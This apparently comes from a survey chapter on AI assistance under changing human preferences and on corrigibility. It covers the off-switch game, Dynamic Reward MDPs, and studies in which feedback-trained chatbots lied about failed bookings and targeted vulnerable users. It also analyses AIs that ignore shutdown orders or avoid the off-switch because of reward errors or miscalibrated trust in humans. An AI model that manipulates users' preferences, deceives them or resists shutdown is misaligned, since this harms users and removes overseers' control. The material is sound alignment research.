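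*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies how a robot can help someone who doesn't yet know what they like. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown at the start. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm in each round, based on the rewards so far, and the robot pulls either that arm or another one. The person then sees which arm the robot pulled and its reward, but the robot never sees a reward. Regret here is how much less total reward the pair gets than if they had always pulled the best arm.

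If the person already knows the best arm and only makes random mistakes, the robot can pull the arm the person has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. With two arms and a person who suggests the better one 60% of the time, the limit is about 50 times the difference between the arms' average rewards.

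The same robot can fail permanently with a person who is still learning. Suppose someone has a familiar restaurant and tries a new one, which is better on average but disappoints on the first visit. They go back to suggesting the familiar restaurant, the robot soon takes it for their favorite, and neither of them finds out that the new one is better. The person would have made this mistake without the robot too, but the robot's wrong model of them stops it from correcting the mistake. A better robot occasionally tries every option, less often over time, and otherwise chooses the one the person has suggested most. Its average regret per round then shrinks to zero, provided that the person suggests the option with the best results so far more often than any other.

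People who learn well on their own aren't always the easiest to help. In a bandit problem where every reward is 0 or 1, a person who stays with an arm after a 1 and switches after a 0 will, when playing alone, keep choosing inferior arms in a fixed share of rounds forever. But if the person suggests arms to a robot that pulls them, each suggestion reveals whether the last pull returned a 1. The robot then has the same information as if it saw the rewards itself, and the pair can do as well as the best possible learner.

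Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated people play a four-armed bandit game for 50 rounds. The table shows how much total reward the robots' help added.

| How the person learns | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with occasional random choices | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a reward, switches after none | 3.75 | −1.97 |
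| Picks each arm with the probability that it is the best (Thompson sampling) | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors arms that could still turn out very good (upper credible limit) | 2.43 | 1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Ignoring learning made the robot worse than no help in four of the five cases. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could be harmful too: a robot trained for the upper-credible-limit learner cost the learner in the first row 2.20. The robot trained for the first learner, however, helped all four of those who had room to improve. Such transfer is encouraging, but it was between simple formulas, and Chan and colleagues did not test the robots with real people. (Hong and colleagues' simulated pilots who hadn't finished learning Lunar Lander were an easier case, since each followed one fixed policy.)

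### Preferences that drift

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences also change without people discovering anything new. Hunger makes people more impatient, and older adults give more weight to close relationships than adolescents do. The passing of time can also reverse a choice. People often plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach.

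An AI can handle changing preferences by giving recent behavior more weight. Suppose someone drinks tea on 100 mornings and then switches to coffee. An AI that counts every morning equally will take another 100 mornings to register an equal split, while one that counts only the last ten will register a coffee majority after six. But the second AI would also mistake a week with relatives who serve only coffee for a change of taste.

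Tracking recent behavior is the right approach only if the assistant should serve the person's latest preferences. Alice wanted her earlier preference to take priority when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Her case is difficult even if the assistant did nothing to change her mind.

### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model for such cases. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual framework of states, actions and rewards. A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) consists of:

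- a set of states s and a set of actions a for the AI;
- a set of cognitive states θ, each covering whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every θ.

The AI can change the person because its action appears in the transition rule for θ. The value of an event can also depend on the person's cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

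Under one definition, an AI's policy influences a person if it makes some sequences of the person's cognitive states more or less likely than they would be if the AI did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This definition does not distinguish teaching from manipulation.

Suppose a user values a day of news at 1 and a day of clickbait at 0, and would keep reading news without the AI. Over ten days, the AI can show news every day. It can also spend the first day, for no reward, getting the user to value clickbait at 3 a day, and then show clickbait for the other nine. If each day is scored by the user's preferences on that day, influencing the user scores 9 × 3 = 27 and showing only news scores 10. If every day is scored by the user's initial preferences, influencing the user scores 0 and showing only news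 still scores 10. Both calculations use the same facts about the user, so collecting more data can't determine which is right.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to the news example.

| Objective | Preferences that judge the outcome | Best plan in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user has on each day | Influence | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
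| Final reward | Those the user has at the end | Influence | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the user has at the start | News | Can hold the user to outdated preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the AI | News | Gives no credit for improving on natural change |
| Constrained real-time | Those of each day, but the AI may not influence them | News | Rules out helpful influence too |
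| Myopic | Those of the current day, with no planning ahead | News | Allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged | One set that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All that the user could come to have | News | Often permits only doing nothing |

Over a long enough period, real-time reward can justify influencing a person for even a slight gain, although it seems natural to have the person living through each day judge that day. Carroll and colleagues proved this for cases with two possible reward functions, predictable transitions and no way back after the change. In these cases, if the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influence becomes optimal once the AI plans far enough ahead. For example, if it takes 100 days without any reward to raise a user's daily satisfaction from 1 to 1.01, influence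 yields more total reward after about 10,100 days.

Final reward gives the AI even more freedom. In the news example, the AI could show unwanted clickbait for nine days and change the user's mind on the tenth. This plan would still score 27 under the user's final preferences, although the user got nothing of value on any of the ten days. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF for chatbots similar to this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

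Under initial reward, the AI gains nothing by making the user easier to please, but it can lock the user into their original preferences. If the user comes to prefer long essays, the AI will keep showing news and may try to reverse the change. Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that optimizes for his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

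The natural-shifts objective would let the AI follow a user who turned to essays independently. It would still make the poet miserable, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition. The constrained objective avoids this by ruling out all influence, but a tutor or a therapy chatbot is largely meant to influence its users.

Myopic reward removes the incentive for plans that are rewarded only later, but it doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait attracts users at first and then erodes their trust, so an AI with a longer horizon would avoid it. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives for influence and adds others.

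A privileged objective works if the designer picks suitable preferences. If the designer picked the preferences the user has after coming to like clickbait, the AI would show clickbait from the first day and score 30, without needing to change the user's mind.

ParetoUD has the strictest safeguard. A policy must score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function that the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. But a strong objection from one version can rule out every policy except doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if the AI turned him into a believer, so doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies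 both versions of him.

The structure of the problem isn't enough to determine the right objective. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to push her to exercise, but is glad of the pushing once she has energy. The states, transitions and rewards are identical to Bob's, yet many people would want the AI to influence Diana and leave Bob alone. No objective defined only by those states, transitions and rewards can do both. Treating θ as part of the ordinary state doesn't help either, because the obvious way of doing so scores each step by the preferences of the moment, which is the real-time objective again.

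### Training on feedback from users

The DR-MDP shows which objectives reward influence, but not whether training will teach a model to exert it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The settings were therapy-like chats, bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions.

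Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged substance abuse when users wanted approval for it, and it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and behaved well with the rest. An average over all users would hardly show the harm. The trained models also often scored no worse on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

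The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in safety data improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. When the chatbot handled bookings, this filtering stopped it from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. Training also made Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters more harmful.

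Williams and colleagues wrote the flaws into their simulated users, so the experiments show that training can find such flaws, not how common they are. Most of the behavior exploited users' existing weaknesses instead of changing what they wanted. The advice setting came closest to a DR-MDP, because the chatbot's advice led users to try something harmful, and their enjoyment of it raised later ratings, but Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and harm was not much greater than with one or two steps. The prediction that longer planning makes influence more attractive therefore remains largely untested.

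On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the update also changed the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment, quoted in Willison's *2nd May 2025* (2025), was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, so the thumbs data may not have been enough to cause it alone.

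Ratings from real users suggest that the incentive exists. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received above-average ratings. When users' values or actions had actually been distorted, ratings were well below average, but they were above average when users' beliefs had been distorted. Asking for feedback later might therefore catch some harms, but someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to complain about it. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers.

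Two studies from 2026 complicate the claim that human feedback is the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models after each training stage. Training on preferences increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points across three datasets. This preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

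These results show that sycophancy in a model isn't by itself evidence of an incentive to influence users. They don't contradict Williams and colleagues, who trained a chatbot repeatedly on fresh feedback from users it could recognize. A chatbot can also treat users differently without such training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

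Yang and colleagues cite studies in which sycophancy made people more dependent, more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. The evidence thus supports the concern that training can find behavior that users reward, and that some of this behavior changes users. But none of these experiments trained an AI on real people over a long period and showed it changing their preferences to earn better ratings.

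### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether an AI should aim to satisfy people's preferences at all. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. Someone choosing a flat might judge each one for cost, quiet and distance from work, decide how much each of these criteria matters at the moment, and then form a preference. An AI that learns only the final preference can't predict how that preference will change when the person gets a new job.

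On this view, asking for a preference can help to create it. In Kanwal and Tran's example, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though both describe the same odds. If the answer depends on how the question is worded, there may be no single earlier preference for the AI to recover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade one value against another.

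One response is to serve informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if they knew more or thought longer. This suits the diner who gave up on the new restaurant too soon and the participants in Shaheen and colleagues' trial who wrongly believed that the ground was slippery. In both cases the person lacks a fact, and the AI can try to work out what they would choose if they had it. But it needs a human model to do so, and it can rarely check the answer against behavior, because it usually observes only what people do without the missing information.

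Relying on informed preferences also doesn't resolve cases where a person's values themselves change. Someone may practice an art until they love it, or stop wanting what they have learned they can't get. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the later preferences here are no better informed than the earlier ones. If Alice knows all the health risks and now cares more about enjoying her food, more information won't help the assistant decide which request to follow.

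Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a general assistant with standards for what a good assistant does. Such an assistant would help people make hard choices without steering them, and would let their values change through reflection or experience but not through manipulation. The researchers note that RLHF raters often already judge whether answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, not which answers they personally want. One practical advantage of such standards is that an AI can't change them just by winning over the user it is talking to. But someone still has to decide which influence counts as manipulation, a question the DR-MDP leaves open. The assistant also needs a human model to learn what each user is trying to do.

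Kanwal and Tran would instead regulate how preferences develop, so that changes remain coherent, grounded in evidence and acceptable to the person on reflection. The last condition is weak if the AI can also influence that reflection, because someone like Bob might sincerely approve of how he became a conspiracy theorist.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose limiting what the AI compares. It would rank plans within a given sequence of contexts, such as a series of user instructions, but have no preference between different sequences. In the news example, the AI would pick the best plan for a news reader or for a clickbait reader, but would never compare 27 with 10, so it would have no reason to turn one kind of reader into the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build this into AI systems at scale.

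### Guarantees for a changing person

If the person is still learning about fixed preferences, guarantees can often still hold in a modified form. The goal of reward learning can be to find the preferences that the person's own estimates converge to, as in one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results. The goal of assistance can be an average regret that shrinks to zero, as in the bandit problem. Both replace the assumption that the person already knows their preferences with an assumption about how the person learns them.

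Guarantees can also allow a person's goal to drift if the AI doesn't cause the drift. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantee for assistance games allows the goal to change, but only if the changes don't depend on what has happened in the game. An AI that influences the person's goal violates this condition.

The news example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the AI converts the user on the first day and shows clickbait for the other nine. An evaluator takes the user's actual preferences on each day and asks which fixed choice would have been best. The answer is clickbait every day, which earns 0 on the first day and 3 on each of the others, for a total of 27. The AI also earned 27, so its measured regret is zero. The calculation is correct, but the AI helped to create the preferences by which the evaluator judges it. (Drivers who react to a robot's plan create the same circularity in the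 robot's predictions.)

A claim that the AI has learned the person's true reward function is incomplete unless it specifies which θ the AI has learned. The AI might accurately learn what the person wanted on the first day, or at any other time, but that doesn't establish that it should act on those preferences.

Guarantees of optimal behavior regain a definite meaning once someone chooses an objective. Carroll and colleagues proved that any DR-MDP with a chosen objective is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose state includes the full history and whose reward arrives at the end. Standard results about optimal policies then apply, but they show only that the AI does well on the chosen objective. ParetoUD offers a weaker guarantee, that no version of the person would expect to be better off without the AI. To prove this, the designer must know every set of preferences the person could come to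 have and how the AI's actions lead to each of them, which requires a far more detailed human model than one with fixed preferences.

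## Deferring to a human whose reliability is misjudged

An AI with a wrong idea of what people want does limited harm if someone can switch it off in time. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In an assistance game, the AI has a reason to be corrigible only if it expects the person to use the switch well, and that expectation is part of its model of human behavior. An error in this model can therefore make correction necessary and lead the AI to resist it.

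### The off-switch game

In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, an AI is considering one action, which is worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first and has three options:

- act immediately, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it, for U, or switches the AI off, for 0.

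Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The AI's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so Δ is never negative. Δ is the expected harm the human prevents if the AI would otherwise have acted, or the expected benefit she preserves if it would otherwise have switched itself off. Δ is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

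All of this depends on how the human's choice relates to U. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would give the AI a mixture of U and 0, and it would do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself. An AI that is certain of U also has nothing to learn from the human's choice, so it will defer only if she never errs. Sometimes an AI is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

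Most supervisors fall somewhere between a toddler and a perfect judge. To model them, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the Boltzmann formula, which makes π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)), and gave the AI a normal distribution over U with mean μ and variance σ². They proved that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is what the AI would lose if her decisions to overrule it had nothing to do with U. The first is what it gains because they do depend on U.

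Suppose μ = 1 and β = 1. If σ = 2, the AI gains 0.40 by deferring to a rational human and 0.21 by deferring to this noisy one. If σ = 1, it gains 0.08 by deferring to the rational human but loses 0.13 by deferring to the noisy one, so it acts without asking her.

Designers can make an AI too uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. With more uncertainty than that, it deferred more but was worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about U in their game. An AI with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the absence of other sources as a third condition on deference,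 alongside the AI's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

### What a wrong estimate of reliability costs

Normal distributions and Boltzmann errors are convenient, but often unrealistic. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that five numbers determine the AI's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error:

- q, the probability that the action is good;
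- G, its average value if it is good;
- L, the average loss if it is bad;
- r₊, the probability that the human allows a good action;
- r₋, the probability that she stops a bad one.

Acting is worth qG − (1 − q)L, and deferring is worth q r₊ G − (1 − q)(1 − r₋)L. Deferring is therefore better than acting when

(1 − q) r₋ L > q (1 − r₊) G,

that is, when the human prevents more harm on average than the good she blocks. (The published theorem and its corollary contain misprints, and these formulas follow the theorem's proof.)

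Wängberg and colleagues treat a human who errs as someone who wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call this unrealistic. The objection doesn't change the formulas, since with only two options every mistake means picking the worse one. It matters more when the AI has to learn about the human from her other choices, as in Benavoli and colleagues' version of the game. They proved that a rational human always keeps control in that version, but a human with limited rationality can keep it only if the AI explicitly represents its uncertainty about her preferences instead of relying on a single best estimate.

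Suppose that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, and that a human correctly judges whether it is good or bad, in either case with probability p. Acting is worth 9 − 4 = 5. If a blocked action is worth 0, deferring is worth 9p − 4(1 − p) = 13p − 4. The AI should therefore defer if p is above 9/13, or about 0.69, and it will choose wrongly if its estimate of p falls on the wrong side of that threshold.

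An AI that estimates p at 0.6 when the true value is 0.9 acts alone and earns 5 on average, which is 2.7 less than the 7.7 it would have earned by deferring. An AI that estimates p at 0.95 when the true value is 0.5 defers and earns 2.5, which is 2.5 less than it would have earned by acting.

The two mistakes lead to about the same average loss, but distrust is more dangerous because the distrustful AI carries out every harmful action it proposes, which is one proposal in ten. The trusting AI carries out only half of its harmful proposals, and most of its loss comes from good actions that the human blocks. It can also discover its mistake, because it expects her to approve 86% of its proposals and she approves only 50%. The distrustful AI never sees her decide anything, so its estimate of her reliability stays wrong.

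A single p also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the human makes. Someone who approves everything is right 90% of the time in this example, yet deferring to her is worth the same as acting alone. Someone who stops every harmful action and half of the good ones is right 55% of the time, but deferring to her is worth 4.5. If the AI knew only how often each of them was right, it would value deferring to the first at 7.7 and to the second at 3.15.

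Overconfidence about an action makes the AI defer too little, just as distrust of the human does. If the AI puts the probability of harm at 0.01 when it is really 0.1, it will defer only to someone it considers right more than 96% of the time. It will therefore act without deferring to a human it knows is right 90% of the time.

The AI may also mistake indecision for unreliability. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may choose differently another time. Developers who force raters to pick a winner could thus teach an AI to trust people less than it should.

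### Obedience and value

The off-switch game does not specify how the AI forms its beliefs about U. In practice, the AI has to form them partly from the human's orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round and may follow it or do something else. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of each action, and only the human knows the weights θ. The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns compared with following every order.

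If the robot's model is right, its best policy is to act on its average estimate of θ given all the orders so far. Milli and colleagues proved that this policy never does worse on average than obeying, and that obeying every order is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns θ, it ends up following only optimal orders. A human who gives the best order 70% of the time will eventually have a robot that disobeys her 30% of the time, to her benefit. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but the gain takes longer because their orders reveal less about θ.

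The robot faces a tradeoff between producing value and being obedient. But the case for disobedience assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct, and Milli and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is wrong.

In the first test, the robot has the wrong β, the parameter for how rational the human is. If the robot estimates the human's preferences, θ, by maximum likelihood, a wrong β only rescales the estimate, as in reward learning, so it doesn't change which action looks best. The Bayes-optimal robot also has prior beliefs about θ, and β determines how strongly an order counts against them. Suppose it is 80% sure that B is worth 1 more than A, and otherwise A is worth 1 more. If the human orders A, the odds that A is better, initially 0.25, are multiplied by exp(β). If the robot assumes β = 1, the odds rise to 0.68 and it disobeys. If it assumes β = 2, they rise to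 1.85 and it obeys. A maximum-likelihood robot obeys in both cases.

In exchange for this robustness, maximum likelihood ignores prior knowledge, even when that knowledge is good. But it also makes the robot obedient early on, when the robot knows little. Milli and colleagues proved that if designers cap the size of θ at a high enough value, a maximum-likelihood robot follows the human's first order whenever some θ would make that order the best one. It therefore follows the first order whenever at least one other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would.

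Getting the features wrong is more serious than getting β wrong. If a robot guide knows only the distance and time of each walking route, and its user likes quiet streets, it will treat many of the user's orders as mistakes and overrule them. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right ones, because they had more ways to explain an order, but they still eventually gained the full autonomy advantage. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

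The robot can also check whether its model is missing a feature that the person cares about. Suppose the guide offers routes of 1, 1.5 and 2 kilometers that take 10, 15 and 20 minutes, and the person orders the middle one. No weights on distance and time make that route better than both of the others, so the order suggests that she cares about something else. Milli and colleagues propose a test in which the robot obeys every order for an initial period. It estimates the most likely θ from each order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed that order given the estimate. If it would often have refused, it probably lacks a feature, and it remains obedient from then on. With an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and equally well when none were.

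### When the AI cannot learn from correction

The test assumes the rest of the robot's model is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an assistance game in which the AI's reward code may contain an error. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error, and the AI calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

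The faulty AI values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it ignores an order to take the safe action, and would do so even if it knew θ exactly. In the 5% of games where the error coincides with θ = 1, the AI loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no game can yield more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

An off switch would not prevent the harm, even if the human could order a shutdown after the AI has chosen the risky action but before the harm occurs. The faulty AI compares a reward of 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for continuing, so it continues. Carey's AI assumes that the human makes mistakes less than 1% of the time, but this trust does not make it obey, because shutting down is never the right order under the faulty reward. The AI can explain the order only as one of those rare mistakes.

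The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Milli and colleagues don't apply here, because they assume that the AI draws correct conclusions about the reward from the evidence. A wrong prior can cause the same failure. If the AI gives θ = 1 a probability of zero, no number of orders will raise that probability.

Carey then tried several repairs. If programmers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But if the AI can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty AI will take that route. A large reward for shutting down makes the AI shut down even when it is working properly. A more careful scheme rewards the AI for shutting down with exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI worse off,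 but not if it brings even a tiny benefit, for instance because the AI can use the switch's parts for something else.

The initial period of obedience may not reveal the error either. Carey imagines an AI that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. If the human repeatedly orders the good one during the initial period, the AI predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. Afterward it carries out the bad one every time, so if the good action is to shut down, it will never obey that order.

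Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module whose code people can verify, rather than on the correctness of the whole prior and reward function. The AI should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much else in its model is wrong. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game but does not construct one.

In the discussion of Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), one of the post's authors replies that the problem is real but that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. The author adds that, as far as they know, the researchers behind assistance games never believed they had solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. This is fair to those researchers, but an off switch is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong.

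An AI can stop listening to a person even without a programming error. Once it has learned all it can about her, it may have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer. This may be harmless if it has learned her preferences correctly, but an AI with a wrong human model can become just as certain of the wrong preferences. In the reply's example, an AI is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person begs for chocolate, the AI may attribute this to a bias against admitting to such plain tastes.

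Commenters on the post suggest letting the AI consider many possible human models, or using methods of inference that don't rely on a single one. This would help whenever the true model, or one close to it, is among those considered. But Carey had already pointed out that to be reliably corrigible, the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning about so many possibilities is intractable.

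Freedman and Gleave show that deference can fail even when the AI's model has no errors. In their example, an AI has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. It would comply if there were only one round, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on and propose the other action. Letting the human also reply "wait" solves this problem, because a rational human then orders a shutdown only if no other action is worth taking.

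Human error is harder to deal with. People judge long, complicated plans less reliably than single steps, so an AI with an accurate model of humans will defer less as its plans get longer. It could ask about one small step at a time, but every question takes up the human's time. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 per question for that time raises the reliability the AI requires from 0.69 to 0.77.

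Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that when their AIs fail, they mostly pause or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human has just rejected. Carey's faulty AI, by contrast, goes ahead with exactly what the human tried to stop.

### When the AI knows more than the human

A perfectly rational human can still be a poor judge of an action if she lacks information that the AI has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI with a piece of code for deleting files from the human's computer. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

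| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the highest possible.

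The human is right half the time overall, but the AI can't use that figure to decide when to defer to her, because her reliability depends on the type of code. She is always right about modern code and always wrong about legacy code, which she refuses when its value is 3 and allows when its value is −1. The AI therefore has to know how reliable she is given what it has seen, which requires a model of what she knows and believes.

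Garber and colleagues proved that an AI loses nothing by always deferring if the human's observations already contain everything relevant that the AI has observed. In the reverse case, it loses nothing by never deferring. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI asks about all code if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the full number, the AI does best by running one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less.

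If the payoffs capture everything the human cares about, she loses nothing when the AI defers less, because the AI maximizes those payoffs. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may leave something out, and then she would miss the chance to object. Deferring becomes optimal again if the AI can tell her everything it has observed. But if it can share only part of what it has observed, being able to share more can make it defer less.

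These results assume that the human takes the AI's policy into account, so she learns something from being asked. In the file example, she can conclude that the code must be modern. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows what can go wrong if she doesn't draw such conclusions. A warehouse robot can either make a fast grasp or ask its operator first. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket will give way, which would make the grasp worth −840 to her. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 0.3. She values a safe grasp at 430, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed.

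The robot is unsure how much she minds accidents, and it has no option to stop by itself. It expects that she would approve anyway, and asking costs 100, so it makes the grasp and the stack falls. If both understood a question as a warning, she would stop the robot and the loss would be only 100. Tong shows that this failure can disappear over repeated rounds, as the operator learns from the outcomes or from the robot's questions that its proposals are hazardous. (Lazarski and Fisac look at signals in the other direction, where the AI interprets the human's action as a message.)

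The robot predicts the operator correctly in this example. But a robot that wrongly expected her to approve would act the same way and get no evidence of its mistake, because it never sees what she would have decided. The distrustful AI in the earlier example has the same problem.

### Designing for deference

One way to keep an AI corrigible is to choose its beliefs so that it will defer. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) maps the combinations of uncertainty and believed human rationality for which an AI asks a human before acting. In one of the paper's games, an AI defends a computer network against an adversary and is unsure of the payoffs. If it believes the human is perfectly rational and on its side, it asks whenever it is unsure which of its actions is better. If it believes the human chooses at random, it never strictly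 prefers to ask. Between these extremes, the less certain the AI is about the payoffs, the more human error it tolerates before it stops asking. Averaged over many simple games with two actions, this relationship is almost linear. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect the AI to defer less in realistic settings with more actions and more adversaries.

Overestimating the human's reliability keeps a single AI corrigible, but it could make an AI less corrigible when there are two. Dable-Heath and colleagues consider two AIs that are unsure whether each has a best action regardless of what the other does, or whether each one's best action depends on the other's, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some beliefs about which game they are in, an AI becomes more willing to ask the human as the human becomes less rational.

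Deliberately inflating the estimate has a drawback even for a single AI. Freedman and Gleave warn that an AI misled into thinking its human is rational will draw false conclusions when she approves something harmful. The AI that puts p at 0.95 when the true value is 0.5 will calculate a 0.6% chance that an action she has approved is harmful, when the real chance is still 10%. If it also learns what she wants from her approvals, it will become very confident in the wrong conclusion.

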